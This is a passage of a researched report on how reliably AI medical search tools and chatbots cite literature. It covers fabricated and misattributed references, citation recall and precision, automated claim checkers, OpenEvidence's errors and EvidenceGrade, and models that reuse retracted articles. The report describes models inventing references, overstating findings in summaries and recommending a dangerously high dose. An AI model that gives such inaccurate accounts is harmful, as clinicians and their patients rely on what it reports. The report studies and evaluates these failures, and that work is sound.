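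Invented references can also enter through the literature itself. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to works that do not exist. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the *Lancet* audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A product that copies references from an article's bibliography could pass one on, although a product that cites only articles in its own collection will not list these works as sources. The danger is small for now, since even the 2026 rate is about one invented reference for every 176 papers.

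### Five free chatbots

In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (March 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested how well general-purpose chatbots find references. They picked 40 research articles at random, ten each from the BMJ, JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. They gave each article's abstract to the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and asked for ten key references, each with a DOI, a PubMed ID and a Google Scholar link. They then asked the chatbot to confirm those details. The researchers checked the resulting 2,000 references, 400 from each chatbot, by hand.

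A reference scored a point for each identifier or link that matched the real one, and another if the original article had cited the same work. These are the numbers of references, out of 400, that earned each point:

| Chatbot | Correct DOI | Correct PubMed ID | Correct Google Scholar link | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 253 | 146 | 346 | 149 |
| ChatGPT | 193 | 131 | 220 | 118 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 33 | 177 | 49 |
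| Perplexity | 55 | 35 | 47 | 61 |
| Gemini | 53 | 27 | 56 | 45 |

Gao and colleagues called a reference a "complete miss" if it scored no points. Overall, 47.8% of references were complete misses, ranging from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. Some of these could be real and useful articles, because a reference to a real article would still score no points if the chatbot got all three identifiers wrong and the original authors had not cited the article. The figure is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on fabrication, and the true rate could be much lower.

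The references are still hard to follow up, because fewer than a third of the 2,000 had a correct DOI and fewer than a fifth had a correct PubMed ID. Asking the chatbots to confirm the details did not solve the problem, which is unsurprising if they answered by generating more text without looking anything up. Perplexity's poor results are more surprising because it is a search product.

The researchers ran the queries between July and December 2025, on free versions that included Grok-2 and GPT-4.1. Those models are now well out of date. Asking for a fixed number of references with full identifiers may also have worsened the results. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents, and found more invalid or inconsistent references when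 the instructions on citing were stricter. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible, since a strict request leaves a model less room to omit details it does not have.

### Newer general-purpose models

The best general-purpose models now invent references much less often. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models. In results published on 2 November, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", which means that a fifth or less of the original effect remains. The label does not mean that the problem has gone, because it would still apply if the trend line showed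 11% fabricated citations.

Medical tests of slightly older models are consistent with these findings. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covered 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for 70 recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines. The graders judged 195 (7.13%) to be fabricated. Wrong details were far more common. The PubMed ID was incorrect in 37% of the references, and 49% were correct throughout. Only 28 of the 350 answers had entirely accurate citations.

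Shin and colleagues tested a later group of models in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises the results. With web search switched on, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 cardiology review articles containing 8,050 references. The researchers compared every reference with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of these problems were pure fabrications, or fewer than two in every thousand references. In 77% of the problem cases, the model gave a valid PubMed ID that belonged to a different article.

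This newer fault, in which a citation carries another article's identifier, can be harder to notice than an invented article. A made-up identifier usually leads to an error message, but another article's identifier opens a genuine PubMed page, and the reader has to compare the titles to see that something is wrong.

Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are just as prone to these errors as niche ones, because the error rate did not differ significantly between them (P = 0.052). The P value narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is poor evidence that the rates are equal. Rao and Callison-Burch found much larger differences between famous and obscure papers, which suggests that the conclusion is wrong.

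Software can catch most of these faults. Shin and colleagues built a checking procedure based on a language model and tested it on 270 references that experts had judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones, including every fabrication and every identifier that belonged to another article. Its specificity of 98.6% implies about three false alarms among the 208 sound references. The test covered only cardiology, but comparing a title with a database record should be no harder in other specialties.

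The rate of hallucinated references still depends heavily on how developers build a system around a model. Shi et al., in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and found that 2.9% to 36.8% of their references were hallucinated, depending on the system. A doctor therefore can't assume that a product never invents references just because it runs on a recent model.

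### OpenEvidence's references

The largest check of a specialised product is the study by Lotan and colleagues in *npj Health Systems*. They gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts across five medical specialties and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated, but three abstracts had attribution errors.

Finding no fabrications in a sample does not prove that the rate is zero. If a check of $n$ independent items finds no faults, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at

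$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 4,979 citations, the upper limit on the fabrication rate is 0.06%, or about one in 1,660. But citations in the same answer are not independent, because they come from the same search. A more cautious calculation counts each of the 150 answers as one item, which gives an upper limit of 2% of answers containing a fabricated citation. Even the cautious limit is a strong result, as one would expect from a product that prints its references from database records.

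A smaller study, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, had a similar result. It compared OpenEvidence with four general-purpose models on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Two reviewers classified every citation, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.70), and counted any article they could not retrieve as fabricated. All 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were verifiable. The reviewers counted 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated.

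Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabricated citations in that study either, but only 3 of its 40 were fully verifiable. Another 34 mentioned guidelines too generally to identify a document. Since a model can avoid fabrication by being vague, a fair test has to count how many references a reader can trace.

Lotan and colleagues also found that most of the articles OpenEvidence cites were recent and high-impact, and that how heavily it relied on a few journals varied by specialty. This probably partly reflects the product's design. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes labels in the reference list for sources that are highly relevant, from top journals or new, and the company has licences for the New England Journal of Medicine and the JAMA Network. New articles in famous journals are often a good choice, but the best evidence on an old drug may be a trial from the 1990s, and the best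 evidence on a rare operation may be in a small surgical journal.

A clinician who uses OpenEvidence can reasonably expect the articles in its reference list to exist, and can therefore check an answer against them. Lotan and colleagues state that they did not test whether the references support the product's clinical claims. Errors of that kind may be more common than nonexistent references, because *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, which reviewed 11 studies of the product, lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among its limitations. An answer could cite 33 real articles from leading journals, recommend a dose that none of them contains, and still get a perfect score for the existence of its references.

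## Whether the cited article supports the claim

An article supports a claim if it states the claim or reports results from which the claim plainly follows. Researchers have to judge each claim separately, because an answer can contain nine well-supported sentences and a tenth, giving the dose, that has no support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that a displayed citation often shows only that a source exists, and sometimes does not show even that. To find out whether a source supports a claim, the reader has to know which source goes with which claim and then read the source.

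### Truth and support

A claim can be true or false, and the sources cited for it can support it or fail to, which gives four combinations:

| | A cited source supports the claim | No cited source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Sound | Unsupported but true |
| **The claim is false** | Faithful to a source that is wrong | Unsupported and false |

Suppose the product gives a dose for the 82-year-old's blood thinner and cites an article. In the bottom left cell, the product has copied the dose accurately, but the article's dose is wrong, or was right until the guidance changed. Opening the article won't reveal this error and will probably reassure the doctor.

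Both cells on the right contain unsupported claims. A misattributed claim is one that the cited article doesn't support but another real source does. Most misattributed claims are true and belong in the top right, though a false claim can also be misattributed if another article makes the same mistake. Misattribution matters even when the claim is true. A doctor who opens the cited article and finds no dose in it can't tell whether the dose is wrong or only the reference is, and has to start a new search.

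Researchers who check citations by hand record separately whether the reference is correct and whether the source contains the cited information. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers looked up every source and sorted the results into four groups. One group was real sources that did not contain the cited information, and another was links that led to a different document from the one named but one that did contain the information. Checking only whether the reference exists would pass the first group and might fail the second, although the second is more useful to a reader.

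### Hard cases

A trial showing that a migraine drug shortens attacks in adults does not support the claim that it does so in children, however likely that claim is to be true. Answers often make such claims less explicitly. For example, a doctor asks about a nine-year-old, and the product replies that the drug shortens attacks and cites the adult trial. The trial supports that sentence read alone, but the doctor will understand it as a claim about a nine-year-old, which the trial does not support. The doctor's reading is the better one to judge the citation by. A checker given only the sentence will miss the problem.

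An answer may also claim causation when the cited article shows only an association. Suppose an observational study finds that people who took statins had less dementia, and an answer cites it for the claim that statins prevent dementia. Confounding could explain the association, so the study doesn't support the causal claim unless its design justifies it. Sometimes, though, the article itself contains the claim that statins prevent dementia. The citation is then accurate and the fault is in the study, which a citation test isn't suited to detect.

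A source may also support only part of a sentence. For example, an answer may state that a drug lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy, but cite a trial that measured only blood pressure. A checker can split that sentence into two claims and pass only the first. But "The drug cut strokes by 30% in patients over 75" loses its meaning if a checker separates the number from the age group, and an article that reports a 30% cut across all ages only partly supports it. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wührl and colleagues that the evidence only partly supported 62.4% of claims in medical fact-checking tasks.

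Sometimes an answer cites a review for a finding that the review only quotes from another study. It seems fair to count the claim as supported, because a reader can find it in the review. But the support is weak, because the review may misquote the original study or quote it only to disagree with it. A systematic review cited for its own pooled result, however, is the original source.

### Citation recall and citation precision

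Two measures summarise how well the citations in an answer support its claims. In the form that Wang, Tan and colleagues use, they are:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their cited sources, taken together, fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim at least in part}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Here is an imaginary answer about the blood thinner apixaban, with five claims and six citations:

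| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. | Drug label | Fully |
| 2. The dose is 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet two of three limits for age, weight and kidney function. | Drug label | Fully |
| 3. Apixaban causes less major bleeding than warfarin. | Trial A | Fully |
| | Trial B | No, it did not compare the two drugs |
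| 4. This also holds for patients over 80 and patients on dialysis. | Trial A | Partly, since it included patients over 80 but nobody on dialysis |
| 5. Patients can take it with or without food. | Review C | No, it does not mention food |

The cited sources fully support claims 1, 2 and 3, so citation recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Four of the six citations give at least some support, so citation precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. Researchers often combine the two into a single score called F1, which is low if either measure is low:

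$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.6}{0.67 + 0.6} \approx 0.63$$

Having both measures helps because a product could easily improve one while worsening the other. Attaching ten articles to every claim would tend to raise recall, but most of the extra citations would be useless, so precision would fall. Citing sources only for the two safest claims would give perfect precision but poor recall.

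Neither recall nor precision accounts for harm. Claim 5 is true but misattributed, since the information about food is in the drug label, and the mistake will harm nobody. Claim 4 could lead a doctor to assume that a trial has shown the drug to be safer for a patient on dialysis. Yet both claims lower recall by the same amount, and the citation for claim 4 earns credit towards precision.

### MedCite

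Wang, Tan and colleagues built MedCite, a system that adds citations to medical answers, partly to find out which ways of citing work best. They used two sets of biomedical research questions, BioASQ and PubMedQA, and drew citations from a collection of 24.6 million PubMed documents.

They compared three methods: citing retrieved passages while writing, writing from memory and finding sources afterwards, and MedCite's combination, in which the model cites retrieved passages and the system then searches again for each sentence and merges the two sets of citations. These are the results for GPT-4o on PubMedQA:

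| Method | Correct answers | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write from retrieved passages and cite them | 75.6% | 56.3% |
| Write from memory, then find sources | 50.6% | 79.0% |
| MedCite | 75.6% | 86.5% |

The method in the second row got half its answers wrong, yet its citations scored far better than those of the first method, which was right three-quarters of the time. Wang, Tan and colleagues explain that the citation measures test whether an article supports a statement, not whether the statement is true, so a system can find a real article to support a statement that is wrong or irrelevant. This is probably not very difficult with millions of documents to choose from. A company could therefore advertise good citation scores for a bad product.

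Even correct answers can have poor citations. Llama-3-8B, a small model, got 94% of the BioASQ questions right when it was given exactly the articles it needed, but the citations fully supported only 57% of the statements in its explanations.

MedCite's higher scores come mostly from the second search, so many of its citations were chosen to justify statements it had already written. A clinician who only wants to verify a dose may not care, as long as the cited article gives that dose.

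Keyword search was better than embedding search at finding citations, although embedding search usually does well at finding material for an answer. With Llama-3-8B, citation recall was 77.5% with keyword search and 65.9% with embedding search. For a claim about chlorotoxin, a scorpion toxin, embedding search returned an article about calitoxin, a different toxin. Many drug names are just as easy to confuse, and an article on a related drug does not support a claim about a dose.

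Medical doctors also judged a sample of the citations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 on whether the sources fully supported a statement and 0.66 on whether a single citation helped. The lower figure suggests that partial support is partly a matter of opinion.

### SourceCheckup

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale to language models in use. Its program, SourceCheckup, has a language model split each answer into separate statements. It then retrieves the text of the cited web pages and judges whether at least one page supports each statement. The study covered seven models, 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

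Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support, and the sources sometimes contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search was among the better performers, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* draws the lesson that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved its sources.

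The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If 30% of statements were unsupported and the errors were spread at random, an answer with six statements would be fully supported only 12% of the time (0.7 to the sixth power), but slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported. A clinician who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

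SourceCheckup's verdicts come from a language model, so their value depends on how accurate that model is. In an early version of the work, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show that the problem was large, but too low to establish small differences between models. GPT-4o is now an old model and the study did not include OpenEvidence, so the percentages cannot be assumed to apply to current clinical products.

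### Findings that grow in the retelling

Many unsupported claims are exaggerations of what an article reports rather than inventions. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured one kind of exaggeration by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific abstracts and articles, including papers from leading medical journals.

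The researchers checked the summaries for three changes. A summary might drop the limits on who the finding applied to, so that "the adults in this trial" became "patients". It might change the past tense to the present, so that "the drug was effective in this study" became "the drug is effective". Or it might turn a description into advice, so that "the treatment lowered blood pressure" became "doctors should offer the treatment".

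Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the original articles did. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. Asking for accuracy seemed to make this more common. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, the opposite of the trend for fabricated citations.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written summaries of the same kind of research. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in how often they generalised is smaller than this odds ratio suggests. If 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation, for instance, about 55% of the models' summaries would have.

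When dozens of trials agree, a summary can reasonably say that a drug *is* effective, rather than that it was effective in one trial's participants. But the summary then needs to cite a source that covers all those trials, because one trial alone does not support the general claim. A doctor who opens the cited article can easily miss the change, because the drug, outcome and number all match even if the participants were all under 65.

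These experiments used summaries of single texts. A medical search product compresses several articles into a few sentences, and details about who took part are easy to leave out. Such products probably have the same problem, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test them.

### What researchers have found in OpenEvidence

The most direct evidence on a specialised product comes from a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. Jessica Bergsbaken, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy, and four colleagues asked OpenEvidence questions about drug treatment and checked both the answers and the summaries of sources.

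UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes errors in OpenEvidence's answers to two of the researchers' questions. When asked about a heart medicine, OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question.

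The two errors need different remedies. A pharmacist can check a wrong dose against the drug label in a minute, because it is a single number. The miscarriage error is harder to catch. Treatment depends on details such as how far the pregnancy had advanced and whether the tissue has begun to pass, and a study of one situation may not apply to another. A product can describe such a study accurately and still mislead, as with the adult trial cited for a nine-year-old. To catch this, a reader would have to open the article and compare its patients with the one in the question.

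WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post by Wisconsin's association of health sciences librarians, draws attention to the work on source summaries and describes the subject as largely overlooked. That seems right, since most tests of these products check whether the answer is correct or whether the references are real, but not whether the references support the answer.

The Wisconsin researchers tested a few queries that they chose themselves, so their results show that errors occur but not how often. The same results could come from a product that gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 20 or in one out of 10,000. Even the lower rate would matter for OpenEvidence, which receives about 28 million queries a month. If every query carried the same risk, it would give about 2,800 dangerous answers a month. Bergsbaken advises clinicians to use such tools alongside other resources.

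No published study appears to have measured citation recall or citation precision for OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or their direct competitors. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether cited articles supported the claims, and the experts in the DeepER-Med comparison rated references only for relevance. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated OpenEvidence's answers on ten common conditions. The product scored 75% for "argument and evidence", but the score applied to whole answers, and the raters were the study's own authors.

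The gap probably exists because checking citations takes so much work. If an expert needed five minutes to open an article and look for a claim, checking the 4,979 citations that Lotan and colleagues collected would take about 415 hours, and two independent raters would need twice that. They would also need journal subscriptions. But a random sample would be enough. If 10% of 1,000 claims, each drawn from a different answer, were unsupported, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. This would be a cheap study by the standards of medical research, and it is odd that nobody has done it for a product with 700,000 monthly users.

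### Automatic claim checkers

A program that could check claims reliably would remove most of that work. A product could run it on each answer before showing the answer, and correct or delete any claim that failed. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes this kind of checking because answers can contain false statements even when the model has retrieved good sources.

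Checkers generally split the answer into claims, find passages related to each claim, and decide whether those passages support it, contradict it or do neither. *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* (Liu, Soroush and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the three verdicts from COVID-19 research. A trial in which remdesivir shortened recovery supports the claim that remdesivir improves outcomes. A finding that two steroids work equally well contradicts the claim that one is better. A sentence about remdesivir neither supports nor contradicts a claim about azithromycin.

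CliVER, a claim checker, scored an F1 of 0.92 on a test set of claims paired with sentences. That test was fairly easy, because people had already picked out the relevant sentences, and the examples labelled as neither supporting nor refuting a claim simply paired it with an unrelated sentence. In a second test, CliVER had to find its own evidence on 19 new claims among about 190,000 trial abstracts. Measured against four clinicians' judgements, 63.2% of its verdicts were correct.

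Language models have improved greatly since then, but the choice of model for the final step still needs care. Wang, Tan and colleagues compared automatic judges with doctors on whether sources fully supported a statement. Small models built for medical text agreed poorly with the doctors, with kappas of 0.18 and 0.26 for two of them. GPT-4o reached 0.41. The best, a small general model from Mistral, reached 0.62, still well below the doctors' agreement with one another. MedCite's own scores come from an automatic judge, so they warrant some caution.

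*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed account of how automatic checkers fail. It examines long answers that language models wrote to questions about mental health and pregnancy care. Clinicians had marked 225 sentences in these answers as false, but when five clinicians reviewed those sentences again, they kept the label for only 86. The reversals show that the job is hard for people too, though the five reviewers had also seen the automatic checkers' verdicts and reasoning, which may have swayed them.

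GPT-5.4 with the best search method flagged about 39 of the 225 sentences. About 22 of those (56.4%) were false, so it found 25.6% of the 86 errors and missed 64. Under a stricter rule, a sentence failed unless the evidence supported every claim in it. It then found 48 errors but flagged 102 sentences, more than half of them wrongly.

The usual remedies did not help. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer used eight times as much text and found no more errors. Searching Google instead of a fixed medical collection found fewer errors. Mistral Small 3, a small older model, found the most errors (34.9%), but it was often right by luck. The researchers found its reasoning sound for only 64% of claims, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4.

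To find out where things went wrong, Huang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, label the faults at each stage, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. The main faults of the best search method and of GPT-5.4 were:

| Stage | Fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | The passage covers a broader or narrower group or topic than the claim | 56.0% of passages |
| | The source is weak or unreliable | 46.5% |
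| | The passage mentions the topic without confirming or denying the claim | 41.0% |
| | The passage is irrelevant | 14.0% |
| | The passage starts or stops in the wrong place | 4.5% |
| Judging evidence | The model treats evidence that does not contradict the claim as if it did, or otherwise infers too much | 6.4% of claims |
| | The model ignores some of the relevant passages | 3.2% |
| | The model is more certain than the evidence allows | 2.8% |
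| | The model fails to reconcile passages that conflict | 2.5% |
| | The model misreads medical terms | 1.4% |

Only 14.5% of the passages had none of the faults in the first stage. GPT-5.4 usually reasoned well about the passages it received, but they seldom contained enough evidence to judge the claim. Stronger models released since then will probably make fewer errors of judgement, but they will still need evidence that addresses the claim.

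Huang and colleagues conclude that this way of checking has fundamental limits, but 86 errors in two specialties are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Their checkers also had a harder task than a citation checker would. They had to decide whether a claim was true using whatever a search of 30 million passages returned. A citation checker starts with a specific article, so it avoids the hardest part of the search if it has the full text.

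A claim and its source can still differ in scope. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, where the source gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The checker has to assume a weight and calculate the dose before it can judge the claim. Another example is a claim that elderly patients need a lower dose. One passage may link age to declining liver function and a second may link declining liver function to lower doses, while neither contains the claim. A strict checker will reject it, and a lenient one will accept many claims that the passages don't justify. When the stakes are high and the checker is unsure, as in these cases, Huang and colleagues recommend passing the claim to a medical expert.

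## Whether the evidence is sound and fits the patient

Even if every article cited in the answer about the 82-year-old's blood thinner exists and supports the claim it is cited for, the dose can be wrong for this patient because the product may have picked the wrong articles. According to Jeannot's *OpenEvidence*, the editorial published with the JAMA usage study warned doctors that a reference does not guarantee that the article was read correctly or that it fits the patient.

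### How an accurately cited answer can mislead

The search may return weak studies and miss strong ones. For example, a doctor might ask whether a vitamin supplement prevents heart attacks. The answer might accurately cite three observational studies in which people who took the supplement had fewer heart attacks, perhaps because of confounding, but omit a large randomised trial that found no benefit. A search that ranks passages only by their similarity to the question does not rank the trial higher for its stronger design.

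An answer can also leave out contrary findings. Suppose six trials have tested a drug for knee pain, and only two found that it helped. The abstracts of those two may best match the question "Does this drug reduce knee pain?", so the answer cites only them. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* advises clinicians to be suspicious of a clean, unhedged answer on a topic they know to be contested. This helps only if the doctor knows that the topic is contested, and a doctor asking about another specialty may not. Some contrary findings are also missing from the literature, because positive results are more likely to be published.

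Guidance goes out of date. For example, an old guideline might recommend daily aspirin for healthy 70-year-olds, and its replacement might advise against starting aspirin because of the risk of bleeding. The old guideline will have far more citations than the new one for years, which can push it up the rankings, as Wang and colleagues saw with older studies in DeepER-Med.

An abstract has room for a study's main result but rarely for the exceptions. For example, the abstract of a hypothetical heart failure trial might report 25% fewer hospital admissions, while a table in the full article shows no benefit for patients with poor kidney function. *Promise or Precaution* describes OpenEvidence as relying on freely available abstracts. The company now has licences with major journals, so this can't be true of every article, but it may still be true of those from other publishers.

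Finally, a good study may not have included patients like the one being treated. If the average age in a blood thinner trial was 70 and the researchers excluded people with severe kidney disease, an answer could report the result accurately and the doctor still wouldn't know whether it applies to an 82-year-old with failing kidneys. Language models often leave out the limits on who took part when they summarise a study, which makes the mismatch harder to see.

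*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used questions from Cochrane reviews and clinical guidelines to test how often language models reach the same conclusions as experts who considered the evidence as a whole. Accuracy was about 90% on structured guideline recommendations but 60–70% on questions from the reviews. This is probably because a structured recommendation gives one course of action, while a review often concludes that the effect is small or that the trials are too poor to settle the question.

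The models also did better on highly cited reviews. Citations don't make a review's conclusion easier to work out, so the models were probably recalling conclusions that appeared often in their training data. If so, they are least reliable on obscure topics. The study did not cover specialised products, but *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* similarly found that OpenEvidence performed best on structured, guideline-based questions and less consistently on complex cases.

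### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. Cochrane and the World Health Organization use it, and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) calls it the most widely adopted tool of its kind.

Reviewers first define the question and gather the eligible studies in a systematic review. They list the outcomes that matter for the decision, including harms. As the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* explains, they then rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, usually as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials traditionally starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

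| Reason | What the reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies' methods have distorted the results? |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree without a good explanation? |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question? |
| Imprecision | Are there too few patients or events to pin down the size of the effect? |
| Publication bias | Are there probably unpublished studies with less favourable results? |

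Each reason can lower the rating by one level or more. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

Suppose three large trials, in patients with an average age of 70, agree that a new blood thinner prevents more strokes than warfarin. For an 82-year-old, reviewers might lower the certainty about strokes from high to moderate because the trial patients were younger on average (indirectness). If the trials recorded only 12 fatal bleeds, reviewers might lower the certainty about fatal bleeding one step further, to low, because there were so few events (imprecision). A single grade for the drug would hide the difference between moderate certainty about the benefit and low certainty about the harm.

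### EvidenceGrade

On 10 July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the evidence behind an answer. The company argued that language models obscure differences in quality when they summarise several sources. It said the feature builds on GRADE and complements formal reviews, which exist for only a fraction of the questions clinicians ask. This is a reasonable argument for a rough grade, because clinicians would often have no grade otherwise.

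Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes the process. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, and gives the evidence as a whole one of these grades:

| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, good prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
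| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes or observational evidence for a treatment question |
| C | Weaker designs, such as narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
| D | Case reports, laboratory studies or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

These letters don't correspond exactly to GRADE's levels. Observational evidence about a treatment can get a B, which the company describes as moderate, but under GRADE it would usually start at low. A guideline's strong recommendation can get an A, although panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, for instance when the disease is life-threatening.

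A rating of a single article can describe its methods, size and patients, but not whether other studies disagree or whether unfavourable results went unpublished. EvidenceGrade does weigh consistency across the papers it retrieves, but it can't weigh papers that the search missed. If the search returned only the two favourable knee pain trials, they would look consistent and might earn a high grade, although a reviewer with all six trials would see that the results conflict.

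The company has acknowledged several of these problems, according to *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, an article by its competitor iatroX. The search may miss relevant studies, especially negative ones. Several papers that analyse the same patients may look like independent confirmation. An answer may cite both a meta-analysis and some of the trials it includes, counting those trials twice. Answers also often combine claims about diagnosis, treatment and safety, which GRADE would rate separately.

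Doctors could also mistake the grade for advice. Mount Sinai's *Evidence Grades*, a library guide, explains that letter grades have no standard meaning. An A from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, means that it recommends the service, but an A from EvidenceGrade could accompany strong evidence that a drug doesn't work. OpenEvidence's slogan for the feature is "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers", so an answer could misstate the findings of excellent studies and still carry an A.

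No outside group appears to have published a test of EvidenceGrade, and OpenEvidence's announcement gave no accuracy figures. In *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, the competitor iatroX suggests comparing its grades with those of trained GRADE reviewers and with existing Cochrane reviews. The Cochrane comparison would take little work because the ratings already exist, but OpenEvidence has a licence for Cochrane's reviews and might simply find the published rating. A fair test would need to exclude the relevant review from the search, or use questions from reviews that Cochrane had finished but not yet published.

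### Retracted articles

Journals sometimes retract, or withdraw, published articles, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. A retracted article often stays online with a notice attached. A language model that learned the article's findings in training can repeat them without mentioning the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access, but the articles were well publicised and their retractions all predated October 2023, early enough to appear in the training data. GPT OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. When a model did identify a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. The models produced only 55 false alarms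 when Thelwall gave them the full text of about 34,000 other articles.

That comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When given the full text, the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. A search product therefore needs current retraction data, rather than a language model that has memorised retractions, and it needs to pass the retraction notice to the model along with the article.

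Models readily use retracted work when no retraction notice accompanies it. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test with one question written from each of 93 retracted articles on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted article 74 times, Grok 3 53 times, and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek may simply have failed to identify the articles, so its result may not reflect caution about retractions. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT judged claims from retracted articles to be true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time.

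Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, made up of the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the article, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 articles. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are designed for research, did not get all five right for any article.

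The overviews matter more in practice, because few people ask whether an article has been retracted unless they suspect it. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for 8.

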